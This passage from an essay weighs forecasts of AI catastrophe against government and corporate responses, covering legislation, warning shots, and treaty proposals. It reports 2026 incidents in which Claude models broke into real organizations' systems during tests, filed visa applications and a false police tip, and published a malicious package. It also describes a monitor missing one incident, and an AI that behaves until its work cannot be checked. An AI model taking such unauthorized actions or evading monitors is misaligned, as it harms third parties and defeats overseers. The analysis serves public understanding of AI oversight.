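Barnett's record on legislation is more mixed. Biden's executive order, which he had called a clear sign that society would respond, required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The order was weak evidence from the start, because the next president can cancel an executive order without Congress.

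The EU went further with its AI Act, which took effect in 2024. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. This supports Barnett's general view of governments, though his forecast was only about the US.

In the US, states acted first. California's governor vetoed a strict safety bill in 2024 but signed a milder one in 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. New York passed a similar law. Supporting such laws could be politically risky. Barrientos reports in *AI Is Buying the 2026 Midterms* that outside groups spent over $15 million for and against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the New York bill, when he ran for Congress.

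The federal government spent much of this period trying to limit state AI laws. Congress almost unanimously rejected a moratorium on them, but Trump later issued an order against them. In February, Axios' *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns* (2026) described the administration's approach as very hands-off and noted that Congress had passed no major AI legislation. A bipartisan draft in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

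In July some of the same lawmakers introduced the FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia (2026) describes it in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* as a stand-alone bill drawn from that broader effort. It would require large developers to undergo independent audits, report incidents and keep assessing catastrophic risks, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also set uniform national standards, and many Democrats object because it would override state laws. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had passed committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor.

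The most drastic proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Reason reported in November that it would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced systems. Hashim and Irwin call it a radical position but say it is gaining traction. The bill hasn't become law, but it is evidence against the idea that politicians would never take the danger seriously.

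The elections made a strong federal law more likely. Hashim expects Congress to pass something tougher than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. On the morning after the vote, he thought Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. They would then need only four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes usually needed to pass a bill in the Senate. To override a veto by Trump, they would need two thirds of both houses, which means 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives if everyone votes. Hashim thinks Trump might sign such a bill after losing so badly, but admits that Trump is hard to predict.

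Democrats also have to agree with each other. *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) argues that the party can't wait until 2028 to deliver the rules that voters backed. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) expects the pressure to divide the party, because it won with many kinds of candidate and little consensus about what to pass.

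### Would these laws prevent a catastrophe?

Attention and legislation are useful only if they change what AI companies do. The existing state laws mostly help outsiders notice danger. For instance, California's law requires companies to report some cases of a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. That is close to Barnett's subject, but his forecast was about requirements for uncovering deception, and a company can report only the deception it has detected.

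The FRONTIER Act might come closer if its auditors had to look for deception, and the mandatory testing Hashim expects might come closer still. With about eight years to go, Barnett's 60–90% still seems reasonable. He was right that politicians would care, but progress has been much less steady than his argument suggested. One president canceled another's rules, and Congress has passed no major law in three years.

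Even if the forecast comes true, institutions may not be good enough. Barnett asked whether the rules would be sensible, and said that they might not catch every deceptive model. Many people who are very worried about AI would agree with much of his forecast. The concerned participants in the study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues mostly expected the US to require testing, but didn't expect that to make a catastrophe less likely.

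The timing of a law may matter as much as its content. Irwin and colleagues report METR's estimate that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic had doubled in a year, largely because AI was speeding up the company's research. A good law passed in 2034 would count as a success for Barnett's forecast, but it would come too late to stop a company from building a dangerous system in 2030.

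## Would a serious AI incident lead to an adequate response?

Strict rules might come sooner if something went badly wrong first. Some institutional optimists expect a frightening incident to persuade people who weren't persuaded by arguments, while many pessimists think governments and companies would fail to respond adequately to even a clear warning. In 2026 AI companies disclosed a series of fairly small incidents, which both sides can compare with their expectations.

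### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

In October 2017, Yudkowsky published an essay claiming there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence. The EA Forum wiki entry *Warning shot* defines a fire alarm as a sign that creates common knowledge that a technology threatens humanity's existence. Knowledge is common when everyone has it and knows that everyone else has it too.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time. Smoke is good evidence of a fire, but people don't want to look foolish by running out while others stay calm. A fire alarm lets them leave without embarrassment. Yudkowsky expected that nothing would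 serve as an alarm for AGI before it arrived, so people would keep waiting for each other to react.

His essay was mostly about whether people would see AGI coming, and it now looks too pessimistic about that. Politicians and company leaders have talked openly about the danger since 2023, so worrying about it is no longer embarrassing. But the change was gradual, and no single event settled the argument.

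### Soares's argument from COVID-19

In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), Soares was similarly pessimistic about responses to disasters. His test case was gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Scientists still dispute whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, but the pandemic showed how much harm a leak could do. In early 2021, Soares advised people who were worried about AI to practice by trying to get this research banned.

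He thought banning the research should be easy compared with coordinating on AI, because only a few researchers wanted to do it and governments often paid for it. If the world couldn't agree on a ban after a pandemic that killed millions, he argued, it wouldn't coordinate on AI, where much more money is at stake and the danger is more abstract. By October 2022, he thought the effort to ban the research had achieved approximately nothing.

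How far this should change anyone's mind depends on how closely the two tasks are related. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives a 50% chance that governments generally respond sensibly to warnings. If they do, the chance of a ban after COVID-19 was 70%, and if they don't, it was 10%. Seeing no ban should then lower the 50% to 25%. But if governments handle each issue so differently that even sensible ones had only a 30% chance of banning this research, the 50% should fall only to about 44%.

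Kokotajlo replied similarly in the discussion under Soares's post. He said that COVID-19 is one example, and that a government can fail at one task while managing a harder one. He suggested that this might leave roughly a 10% chance of sane government behavior on AI.

Another commenter said governments had managed a harder task in slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, since far more countries wanted those weapons than gain-of-function research. Lawrence Chan answered that the US and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop smaller countries from getting the bomb, and could put pressure on them. With AI, the strongest countries would have to restrain themselves.

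The September 11 attacks are a better example of a fast response. Within ten weeks, Congress expanded the government's surveillance powers and created a federal agency to screen airline passengers. But the US also invaded Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that some officials already wanted to topple the Iraqi government and used the attacks as an excuse. Politicians could use an AI accident to ban superintelligence in the same way, but only if enough of them already wanted a ban.

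A defender of Soares argued that AI would require a government to perform better than any government ever has. That claim depends partly on how hard alignment is. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy could think that a response about as good as the one to the Y2K bug would be enough.

### Hope for companies rather than governments

Hubinger, who wasn't counting on governments, replied to Soares that he mainly hoped a warning shot would change the behavior of AI companies that already took the risk somewhat seriously, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, also thought the main benefit would be more alignment work and more willingness to use its results.

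Two other commenters estimated the odds that a warning shot would help. Thomas Larsen gave less than a 10% chance of a warning shot. If one happened, he gave an 80% chance that civilization would put more resources into alignment and be more careful about building powerful AI, and then a 70% chance that this would be enough. Eli Lifland, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, gave a 75% chance of at least one warning shot, a 50% chance that people worried about AI would have a good plan ready, a 35% chance that they would have the influence to carry it out, and a 5% chance that the plan would prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise happen.

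Larsen's numbers imply a 56% chance of success after a warning shot, and Lifland's imply about 0.9%. They are estimating different things, because Larsen's figure includes cases that would have gone well anyway, while Lifland counts only cases that were heading for disaster. Larsen also said his 70% depended mainly on how hard alignment is, so he and a technical pessimist could expect the same reaction from companies and still disagree about whether it would be adequate.

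### Gain-of-function policy since the pandemic

The US government had restricted gain-of-function research before COVID-19. In October 2014, after several nonfatal accidents at federal laboratories, it paused funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and began to review proposals one at a time.

In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries that lack adequate oversight. It also suspended federally funded research of this kind in the US until officials had written a new policy, and they missed the 120-day deadline for writing it. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The order called for a plan to cover privately funded research but didn't itself restrict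 that research.

This doesn't meet Soares's test, because he was looking for global bans or something equally impressive. The order covers one country's spending, and a later president could cancel it. In the same month, World Health Organization members adopted a pandemic agreement, but it doesn't ban gain-of-function research and the US isn't part of it. On their website, Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged in August 2025 that the US seemed inclined to stop paying for the research, but said it continued largely unrestricted around the world.

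However, the order suggests that a disaster can still influence policy years later, once people who care about it win power, so "approximately nothing" is no longer a fair description. A delay of more than five years might be acceptable if AI develops slowly, but not if takeoff is fast.

The size of a disaster seems to be a poor predictor of the size of the response. A few harmless accidents led to a funding pause within months, while the COVID-19 pandemic led to nothing similar for five years. One likely reason is that the origin of COVID-19 quickly became a partisan issue in the US.

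### Eight criteria for a useful warning

A framework published on LessWrong in 2026 is meant to predict which AI incidents would lead to effective action. It assumes that building superintelligence with anything like today's understanding would kill everyone, so effective action here means restraint on AI development. The table applies the framework's eight criteria to a pandemic that someone causes with AI's help.

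| Criterion | Question | AI-caused pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Will it happen? | Plausible, since AI can already help people develop dangerous pathogens |
| Timely | Will there still be time to act? | Uncertain |
| Visceral | Will it make a strong impression? | Yes |
| Sudden | Will people experience it as a single moment? | Yes |
| Unexpected | Will it surprise people enough to change their minds? | Yes |
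| Attribution | Will people think AI caused it? | Probably not |
| Backlash | Will they want less AI development? | Probably not |
| Response availability | Is a good policy ready, with people in place to promote it? | Left out of the analysis |

A severe pandemic could exhaust governments without slowing AI companies much. By the time officials had time to consider AI, it might be too late.

Attributing an incident to AI is a bigger problem. Researchers still don't know where the 1918 flu began, and proving that AI helped to create a pathogen would be harder than tracing an outbreak. The pathogen might show no sign of AI's involvement. An AI company's records might, but the company may not have kept them, may not want to share them, or may never have had them if the culprit used a model that anyone can download.

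Even if everyone blamed AI for an outbreak, they might not want less AI. Doctors would probably use it to design vaccines, and companies could say that the world needs better AI to defend against the next outbreak. Governments might also stockpile masks and monitor wastewater, which could save many lives but wouldn't make superintelligence safer.

The criteria are hard to meet all at once. If an event had an 80% chance of meeting each of the eight, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 17% chance of meeting them all. But a very strong result on one criterion could probably make up for a weak one on another. For example, a disaster that killed a million people might lead to an adequate response even if it didn't surprise people.

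Whether someone considers a response adequate also depends on how pessimistic they are about alignment. Suppose governments responded to the pandemic by making every AI company test whether its models can help design pathogens. Someone who thinks alignment is manageable could call this a sensible response to the danger that had appeared. Under the framework, it would be close to a failure because companies could still build superintelligence.

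### Elmore on preparation

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks a warning is useful only to people who already know what it would mean. She imagines an AI that runs intensive-care machines and decides that several thousand patients would be better off dead. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have moved on, and some of the rest are arguing about end-of-life care.

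Elmore thinks an event will move people to act only if it gives them information they already knew would show AI to be dangerous, they recognize it quickly, and it points to something they can do. ChatGPT met all three conditions for her. She knew enough about language to understand what it meant that a computer could hold a conversation, and within months she left her job in another field to campaign for a pause.

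This can be consistent with the idea that a warning has to be unexpected. Elmore had clear beliefs about what computers couldn't do, and ChatGPT contradicted them. Someone with no particular beliefs about AI might be amazed by ChatGPT without concluding anything from it.

### Gwern on conclusions and observations

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, objects to the idea of a warning shot in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, arguing that it is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, or people would call it a disaster. So anyone who wants to can dismiss it as a small bug that is already fixed.

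His example is Sydney, a personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. It threatened users, and many of them found this funny because it couldn't carry out the threats. Microsoft patched the chatbot, and people got used to it. Engineers call a similar process normalization of deviance. For example, a plant has repeated near misses without an explosion, and the staff conclude that the near misses weren't dangerous.

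Definitions of the term support his complaint. The EA Forum's entry defines a warning shot as a global catastrophe that reduces the risk of extinction by making people more concerned. By that definition, a warning shot can't fail, because an ignored catastrophe wouldn't count as one.

Still, people can avoid the circularity by writing down beforehand what would change their minds. The forecasters in the study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues did something similar when they estimated how likely specific events were to happen by 2030. A skeptic who gives an event a 1% chance can't easily call it unremarkable if it happens.

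### Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. No one died immediately, and AI Impacts, which has catalogued past warning signs and the policies that followed them, classes an event's harm as low if nobody dies. But Americans' support for building nuclear plants soon fell from about 60% to about 45%, while opposition rose from about 30% to about 45%. Support recovered briefly, then fell again, and Just Security describes a steep drop by the mid-1980s.

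Earlier American nuclear accidents had killed people but got much less attention. Part of the difference was luck. *The China Syndrome*, a popular film about a company covering up a near-meltdown, had opened less than two weeks before this one, and there was little other news that week. The plant's owner also had to retract reassuring statements, which made people suspect a cover-up. As Elmore would expect, the public already had a story that the accident seemed to confirm.

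The regulatory response to Three Mile Island was large but not very effective. President Carter appointed a commission, and the government reorganized the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The agency later reported that it often failed to inspect plants and that its inspectors sometimes didn't know enough to see what needed fixing. The industry policed itself more effectively, partly because its engineers understood reactors. This somewhat supports Hubinger's hope that companies would respond to a warning even if governments didn't.

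People also overstate the accident's role in stopping nuclear power. The long gap in new American plants began in 1978, a year before the accident, and rising costs and earlier rules explain much of the slowdown. So the case shows that a nearly harmless accident can frighten a country, but it is weaker evidence that the fear leads to good rules.

### The incidents of July to October 2026

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, and Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. It had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside company's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet.

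Anthropic then found more cases. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which it published in October, described actions on real websites, some run by government agencies. These actions included submitting forms and getting around restrictions on public data, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The table shows how long some of the cases went unnoticed.

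| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to three organizations' systems | From April | July 24 | July 30 |
| Access in a fourth case | January | August | September |
| 20 visa applications to the State Department | May and August | Late September | October 9 |
| A false murder tip to Philadelphia police | July | Late September | October 9 |

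Hardly anyone outside Anthropic noticed the incidents. The two organizations it could reach in July hadn't detected anything. Anthropic had all the necessary records and took one day to find the first three incidents, so it could have found the earliest of them months sooner if it had looked. The review also missed a case from January, which staff found only while gathering records for METR.

The UK's AI Security Institute was an exception. On August 4 it reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests. In that case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

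Ordinary defenses limited some of the damage. A public software repository automatically removed a malicious package that one model had uploaded, though 15 outside systems had already run it. The State Department processed none of the visa applications, and Philadelphia police treated the tip as spam. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this sort of resilience. But when a defense works without drawing attention, people can miss the warning. Nobody at these organizations seems to have realized that an AI was responsible.

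### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day its review began. By the end of August it had resumed them with several changes, which it lists in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Software now monitors the tests and blocks a model that tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online. Outside testers must check that their environments are sealed and must tell models exactly which systems are off limits. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still paused.

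Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had acted recklessly to finish their tasks. Anthropic said it had been wrong to rely so heavily on what the models said they believed. It still found no sign that the models had goals of their own or had tried to hide what they did.

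Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but it came more than a month after the original announcement. Anyone who read only the first reports would have learned that someone had left a connection open. Elmore's hospital story has the same problem, because a more ordinary explanation reaches the public first.

Some of the repairs may not last. Anthropic tested whether its monitoring would have caught the three main incidents. The system that blocks actions in real time reliably caught this sort of behavior. The system that reviews records afterward missed the most serious incident because it classified the incident as a simulation, based on the model's reasoning. In a simulated version of that incident, the original model did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic isn't sure how well these results predict real-world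 behavior.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations in October, after further cases came to light. Anthropic's August fixes had focused on cybersecurity tests and risky training, so models could still cause trouble elsewhere.

Hubinger's hope therefore looks at least partly justified for his own employer. OpenAI's record is more mixed, because it dismissed safety staff and gave outside assessors limited access.

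### What governments did

In early August the White House discussed a new testing plan with the leading companies. Park (2026), writing for the South Korean news site iNews24, reports that companies would give the government and trusted partners access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The plan came from an order that Trump had signed in June, so it was not a quick reaction to the July incidents. The tests measure how good a model is at hacking, which doesn't show whether it is inclined to hack against instructions.

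Much of the plan was secret, including the scores that would cause concern. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reports that lawmakers criticized the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers until US systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). That may have been reasonable for American security, but Britain's institute was one of the few outside bodies that had caught a model misbehaving.

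*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) describes the clearest reaction. On October 9, the administration, which had until then relied on voluntary arrangements, told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. Its Super Intelligence Force said this was "not optional", but the statement didn't mention any penalty for companies that fail to comply.

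### How the incidents score

The incidents clearly happened, and probably early enough for people to act. They were easy to attribute to AI because the companies themselves announced them, although people could also blame the mistaken internet connection. The incidents weren't very visceral, since nobody was hurt and most of the victims didn't know they had been affected until Anthropic told them.

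The disclosures weren't sudden either. They came out over eleven weeks, and by October another one may have seemed routine, as Gwern would predict. Safety researchers had warned about this kind of behavior for years, but it probably surprised many officials.

There was some backlash, including a letter from some of Anthropic's leaders and many of its employees calling for more coordination on the pace of AI development. The company said it wanted a verifiable way to do this as soon as possible. But when the White House made reporting compulsory, it promised in the same statement that America would lead the world in superintelligence. The response may have taken this form because officials had incident reporting and pre-release testing ready to use, while no government had an agreement to slow development ready.

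An institutional optimist can reasonably say that the system worked quite well for incidents this small. One company's disclosure led another to search its records, both published embarrassing results, and Anthropic fixed several faults within weeks. The US government went from voluntary reporting to a stated obligation in less than three months. An incident that injured people would presumably get a stronger response.

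A pessimist can accept all of this and point out that the public still depends on companies to find and report their own mistakes. Anthropic started looking for its own only after another company's scandal. A more capable model might hide its actions better, and none of the measures so far would stop a company from building one. The pessimist can also doubt that a larger incident would help, since COVID-19 was enormous and the policy response was still slow and partial.

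The new reporting rule will be easier to judge once a company breaks it. Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune, but the delay came before the rule existed. If another company takes two months, the White House will have to decide whether to punish that company.

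## Who holds one belief without the other?

Some people think alignment is extremely hard but still put their hopes in governments. Others think it is fairly easy but don't want governments to take charge of it. The superforecasters' numerical answers suggested that some people hold such mixed views, but didn't explain why. Several writers have given their reasons at length, and they mean quite different things by "institution".

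### From dying with dignity to an international halt

In 2022, Yudkowsky was extremely pessimistic about both alignment and institutions. He wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment, "or even try very hard", and that people should aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity by the log odds of survival. On that scale, raising humanity's chances from 0.001% to 0.002% counts about as much as raising them from 1% to 2%, so work that would almost certainly fail could still be worth doing.

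Yudkowsky imagined a researcher at DeepMind warning that a system might be planning to kill people. The managers would ask what to do, and nobody would know. The managers would then carry on, because the warning was uncertain and rivals were close behind. Yudkowsky didn't think better managers would help much. He expected that if DeepMind and Anthropic both stopped, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

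In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a March 2023 article for TIME magazine, he called on governments to impose an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, and said they should be willing to bomb a data center that violated it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, changed its strategy in the same year. MIRI (2024) explained that it had long put more hope in a technical solution because a worldwide ban would so obviously be difficult. It then lost more of its hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, while politicians and the public reacted to the danger more sensibly than it had expected. At one US Senate forum, for example, the majority leader opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom.

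Only the second of these is good news about institutions, and it didn't make MIRI optimistic. The update said that policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan seemed even less likely to. One MIRI researcher, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed with the new emphasis because she expected more from persuading AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. Nearly three years later, Congress hasn't passed a major AI law, so her doubts about regulation look reasonable.

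### What a halt would require

MIRI wants governments to start by building an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous AI development if they decide to. In MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the off switch leads to an internationally coordinated halt.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for such a halt. The United States and China would lead it and bring in other countries. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes through its 15 articles, which would require governments to do the following:

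| Task | What governments would have to do |
|---|---|
| Limit training | Ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and approve and monitor those above 10²² |
| Find existing chips | Move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) into a monitored facility |
| Control new chips | Track the production and sale of AI chips and the machines that make them |
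| Restrict research | Ban or supervise work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips |
| Accept inspections | Admit inspectors at short notice and protect whistleblowers |
| Stop violators | Use sanctions first, and cyber or military attacks as a last resort |

These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so it would be illegal to train it again.

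The ban on research is there because training methods keep improving. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, after a little over four more years of research, someone could match today's largest legal training run with a hundredth of the computation, and so stay below the monitoring threshold.

The halt also has to cover the whole world. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the US and China stopped, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They want governments to be ready to maintain the halt for decades.

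### Does MIRI now trust governments?

MIRI is mostly pessimistic about governments as well as alignment. It thinks a halt is unlikely, but less unlikely than solving alignment in time. To illustrate with invented numbers, someone might give alignment research a 3% chance of success and a halt a 1% chance. If they then lower their estimate for alignment to 0.5%, a halt becomes the better plan, even though their opinion of governments hasn't changed. MIRI's opinion of governments improved somewhat in 2023, but from a very low starting point.

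The treaty also requires relatively little technical judgment from governments. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines TSMC uses. Inspectors can find and count chips without knowing an AI system's goals. A licensing system, by contrast, would need regulators who can tell whether a superintelligence is safe, and Scher and colleagues think nobody can do that. MIRI even worried that regulators would struggle to tell when to end a halt. That is one reason Soares suggested working on making humans smarter instead, since success would be much easier to recognize.

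Abecassis describes the halt as a defensive coalition, like past alliances between enemies who faced an urgent shared threat. Leaders don't have to be especially wise or generous to form such an alliance, as long as they understand the threat. Scher and colleagues say that leaders don't yet understand it, but they believe leaders would act if they did. This is optimism about coordination, though it depends on governments first noticing the danger.

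It is also hard to reconcile with some of what MIRI's own people have written. In 2022 Yudkowsky warned that people don't suddenly become more reasonable and careful when they are scared, and Soares thought the aftermath of COVID-19 showed much the same thing. MIRI replies that many policies lack political will and then suddenly gain it. But many others never do. When Scher and colleagues (2026) published their proposal in conference proceedings in July, they still wrote in the abstract that the political will didn't exist.

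The treaty is best read as a description of what competent governments would do. Its first steps are small, such as a joint US–Chinese promise not to attack critical infrastructure with AI, and countries could get better at cooperating with practice. Later, though, US and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve every monitored training run, and the treaty's governing council could act only by consensus. Governments that kept this up for decades would be far more competent than MIRI has usually expected.

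### Disempowerment without a takeover

MIRI's proposal is meant to stop AI systems from taking over. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI system tries to seize it. They think societies serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the US, about 60% of national income has gone to labor for over a century. If AI does nearly all the work, companies and governments will no longer need people in these ways.

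The nearest existing example is a state that gets most of its revenue from oil. Its government can ignore its citizens more easily because it doesn't depend on their taxes. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike that halves wages costs it 40% of its revenue, so it has a strong reason to negotiate. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and wage taxes bring in only 10% of revenue, the same strike costs it 5%.

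Voting might not be enough to replace this leverage. Governments also depend on police officers and soldiers who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. An AI security force that reliably obeyed its commanders would remove this check, and the more reliable it was, the more attractive it would be to a government. In this case, success at alignment would make the institutional problem worse.

Competition makes the process hard to stop. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster. A country that keeps a human army may fear a neighbor that replaces its soldiers with AI. Even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks, the owners' combined choices can produce a society that hardly anyone wanted.

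Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI and sharing out the money, would leave people dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies could also spend their AI profits on lobbying against the tax. People might not notice the problem in time, because the economy would be growing. In one simplified model, wages rise for a while as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do them all.

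The comparison with oil states has limits. Norway stayed a healthy democracy after it found oil, probably because it already was one. People in democracies still have votes, savings and jobs, and could use them to secure a share of AI's profits before they lose their bargaining power. The comparison is much stronger if AI replaces workers within a few years rather than over several generations.

Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems isn't enough. They don't claim that it's easy, so a technical pessimist can agree with them. Their paper shows that someone can be very pessimistic about institutions without assuming that alignment will fail, but it isn't evidence that many people who are this pessimistic about institutions are optimistic about alignment.

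### Aschenbrenner's criticism of the current effort

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI later dismissed, had a milder mixture of views. In 2023 he complained that nobody was really working on the hard part of alignment. He thought the world had about 300 alignment researchers and at least 100,000 other AI researchers. About seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 employees were on its team for aligning very capable systems. Outsiders assumed that a large group of experts had the problem under control.

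He didn't think much of the research either. Some of it was mathematical theory with little connection to real AI systems. The most plausible plan was to use each generation of AI to help supervise the next, and he thought it embarrassing that the best plan involved so much improvisation.

But he took all this as a reason for hope. The effort so far wouldn't have been enough to build GPT-4, he argued, so its failure to solve alignment was hardly evidence that alignment was impossible. He added that researchers could now test their ideas on real models, and that the field could grow quickly, since the number of alignment researchers would more than quadruple if 1% of those 100,000 people switched to alignment. He wanted something like Operation Warp Speed, the US government's program to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, for alignment.

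Aschenbrenner expected society to react late but strongly, as it had to COVID-19. In February 2020 he had despaired because nobody seemed to care, but within weeks much of America was in lockdown. Soares drew the opposite lesson from the pandemic, but he was looking at gain-of-function research rather than the emergency itself. Aschenbrenner's optimism therefore depends on AI causing a visible emergency while people still have time to respond.

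One reader agreed with most of his criticisms but thought he was hopeful about the wrong thing. The reader doubted that alignment was possible, since people and countries want conflicting things, but thought that eight billion people could stop 100,000 AI developers if they tried. Conflicting values are a weak argument against alignment in the sense used here, because an AI system could still do what its own developers intend. But the comment is a clear example of someone outside MIRI who is pessimistic about alignment and hopeful about institutions.

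### Belrose and Pope on controllable AI

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are much more optimistic about alignment. In a 2023 essay arguing that AI is easy to control, they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, according to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a critical reply by Steven Byrnes.

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose sets out one of the main arguments she shares with Pope. Developers can read and change every number inside an AI system, whereas parents can't see or edit what is happening in a child's brain. Training repeatedly nudges all these numbers in whatever direction improves the system's score. A secret plan to kill people wouldn't help the score, so Belrose expects training to weaken it. She and Pope also think each generation of controllable AI could help control the next, even when AI is far more capable than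 humans.

In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Soares objected that having the numbers is very different from understanding them. A commenter on Byrnes's reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, pointed out a gap in the argument about generations. People might keep a system under control by monitoring it closely, without making it share their goals. It could then behave well until they gave it work too difficult for them to check, such as designing its successor. Belrose's response to other criticisms doesn't fill this gap. She said her arguments cover many kinds of AI as long as developers directly adjust a system's internals during training.

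The incidents of 2026 count somewhat against Belrose's view, since training didn't stop Anthropic's models from acting recklessly. But Anthropic found no sign that the models had secret goals, which is the danger she thinks training removes.

Belrose distrusts governments. She expects the pause they would impose, unlike the one campaigners want, to leave out important countries, contain loopholes, and make safety researchers wait for official approval. She thinks the decision to end it would become part of the culture war, and chips would keep improving in the meantime. If their performance for the price doubles every two and a half years, it rises 16-fold in ten years, so suddenly ending the pause could produce the fast takeoff she fears.

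MIRI's treaty deals with some of this, since it restricts research on better chips and is meant to cover the whole world. But Belrose thinks a global pause would be even worse, because an authority strong enough to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny. Barnett, who expected governments to respond to the danger, had the same worry about an indefinite pause. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan carries some of this risk, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That could happen only if the superintelligence obeyed them, so this part of their case is strongest if alignment succeeds.

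Pope's distrust of centralized power follows from his technical optimism. If AI systems are obedient and easy to copy, a rich organization can buy as much loyal intelligence as it can afford. A government could have AI read everyone's messages without thousands of willing censors. Pope particularly objects to a panel that approves each new use of AI. Such a panel could reject uses for political reasons, and its staff would have an incentive never to admit that anyone had solved alignment.

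He supports some regulation. He thinks a pause that affected every leading company equally would probably spread power more widely, because others could catch up. He also wants laws against governments using AI for mass censorship, and thinks safety regulators should have to use narrow, objective criteria.

### Which institutions, and which part of their competence?

Belrose's optimism depends on institutions too, because somebody has to notice when a system misbehaves and retrain it. She trusts AI developers to do this through ordinary trial and error, but trusts regulators much less. Pope is more wary of companies because he expects a few rich ones to dominate AI.

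| Position | Where the hope lies | Main source of distrust | Part of institutional competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | The US and China, once their leaders understand the danger | AI companies, and regulators who would have to judge safety | Noticing the danger, then coordination |
| Kulveit and colleagues | New ways to preserve human influence, which nobody has worked out | Companies and states under competitive pressure | Coordination and correcting errors |
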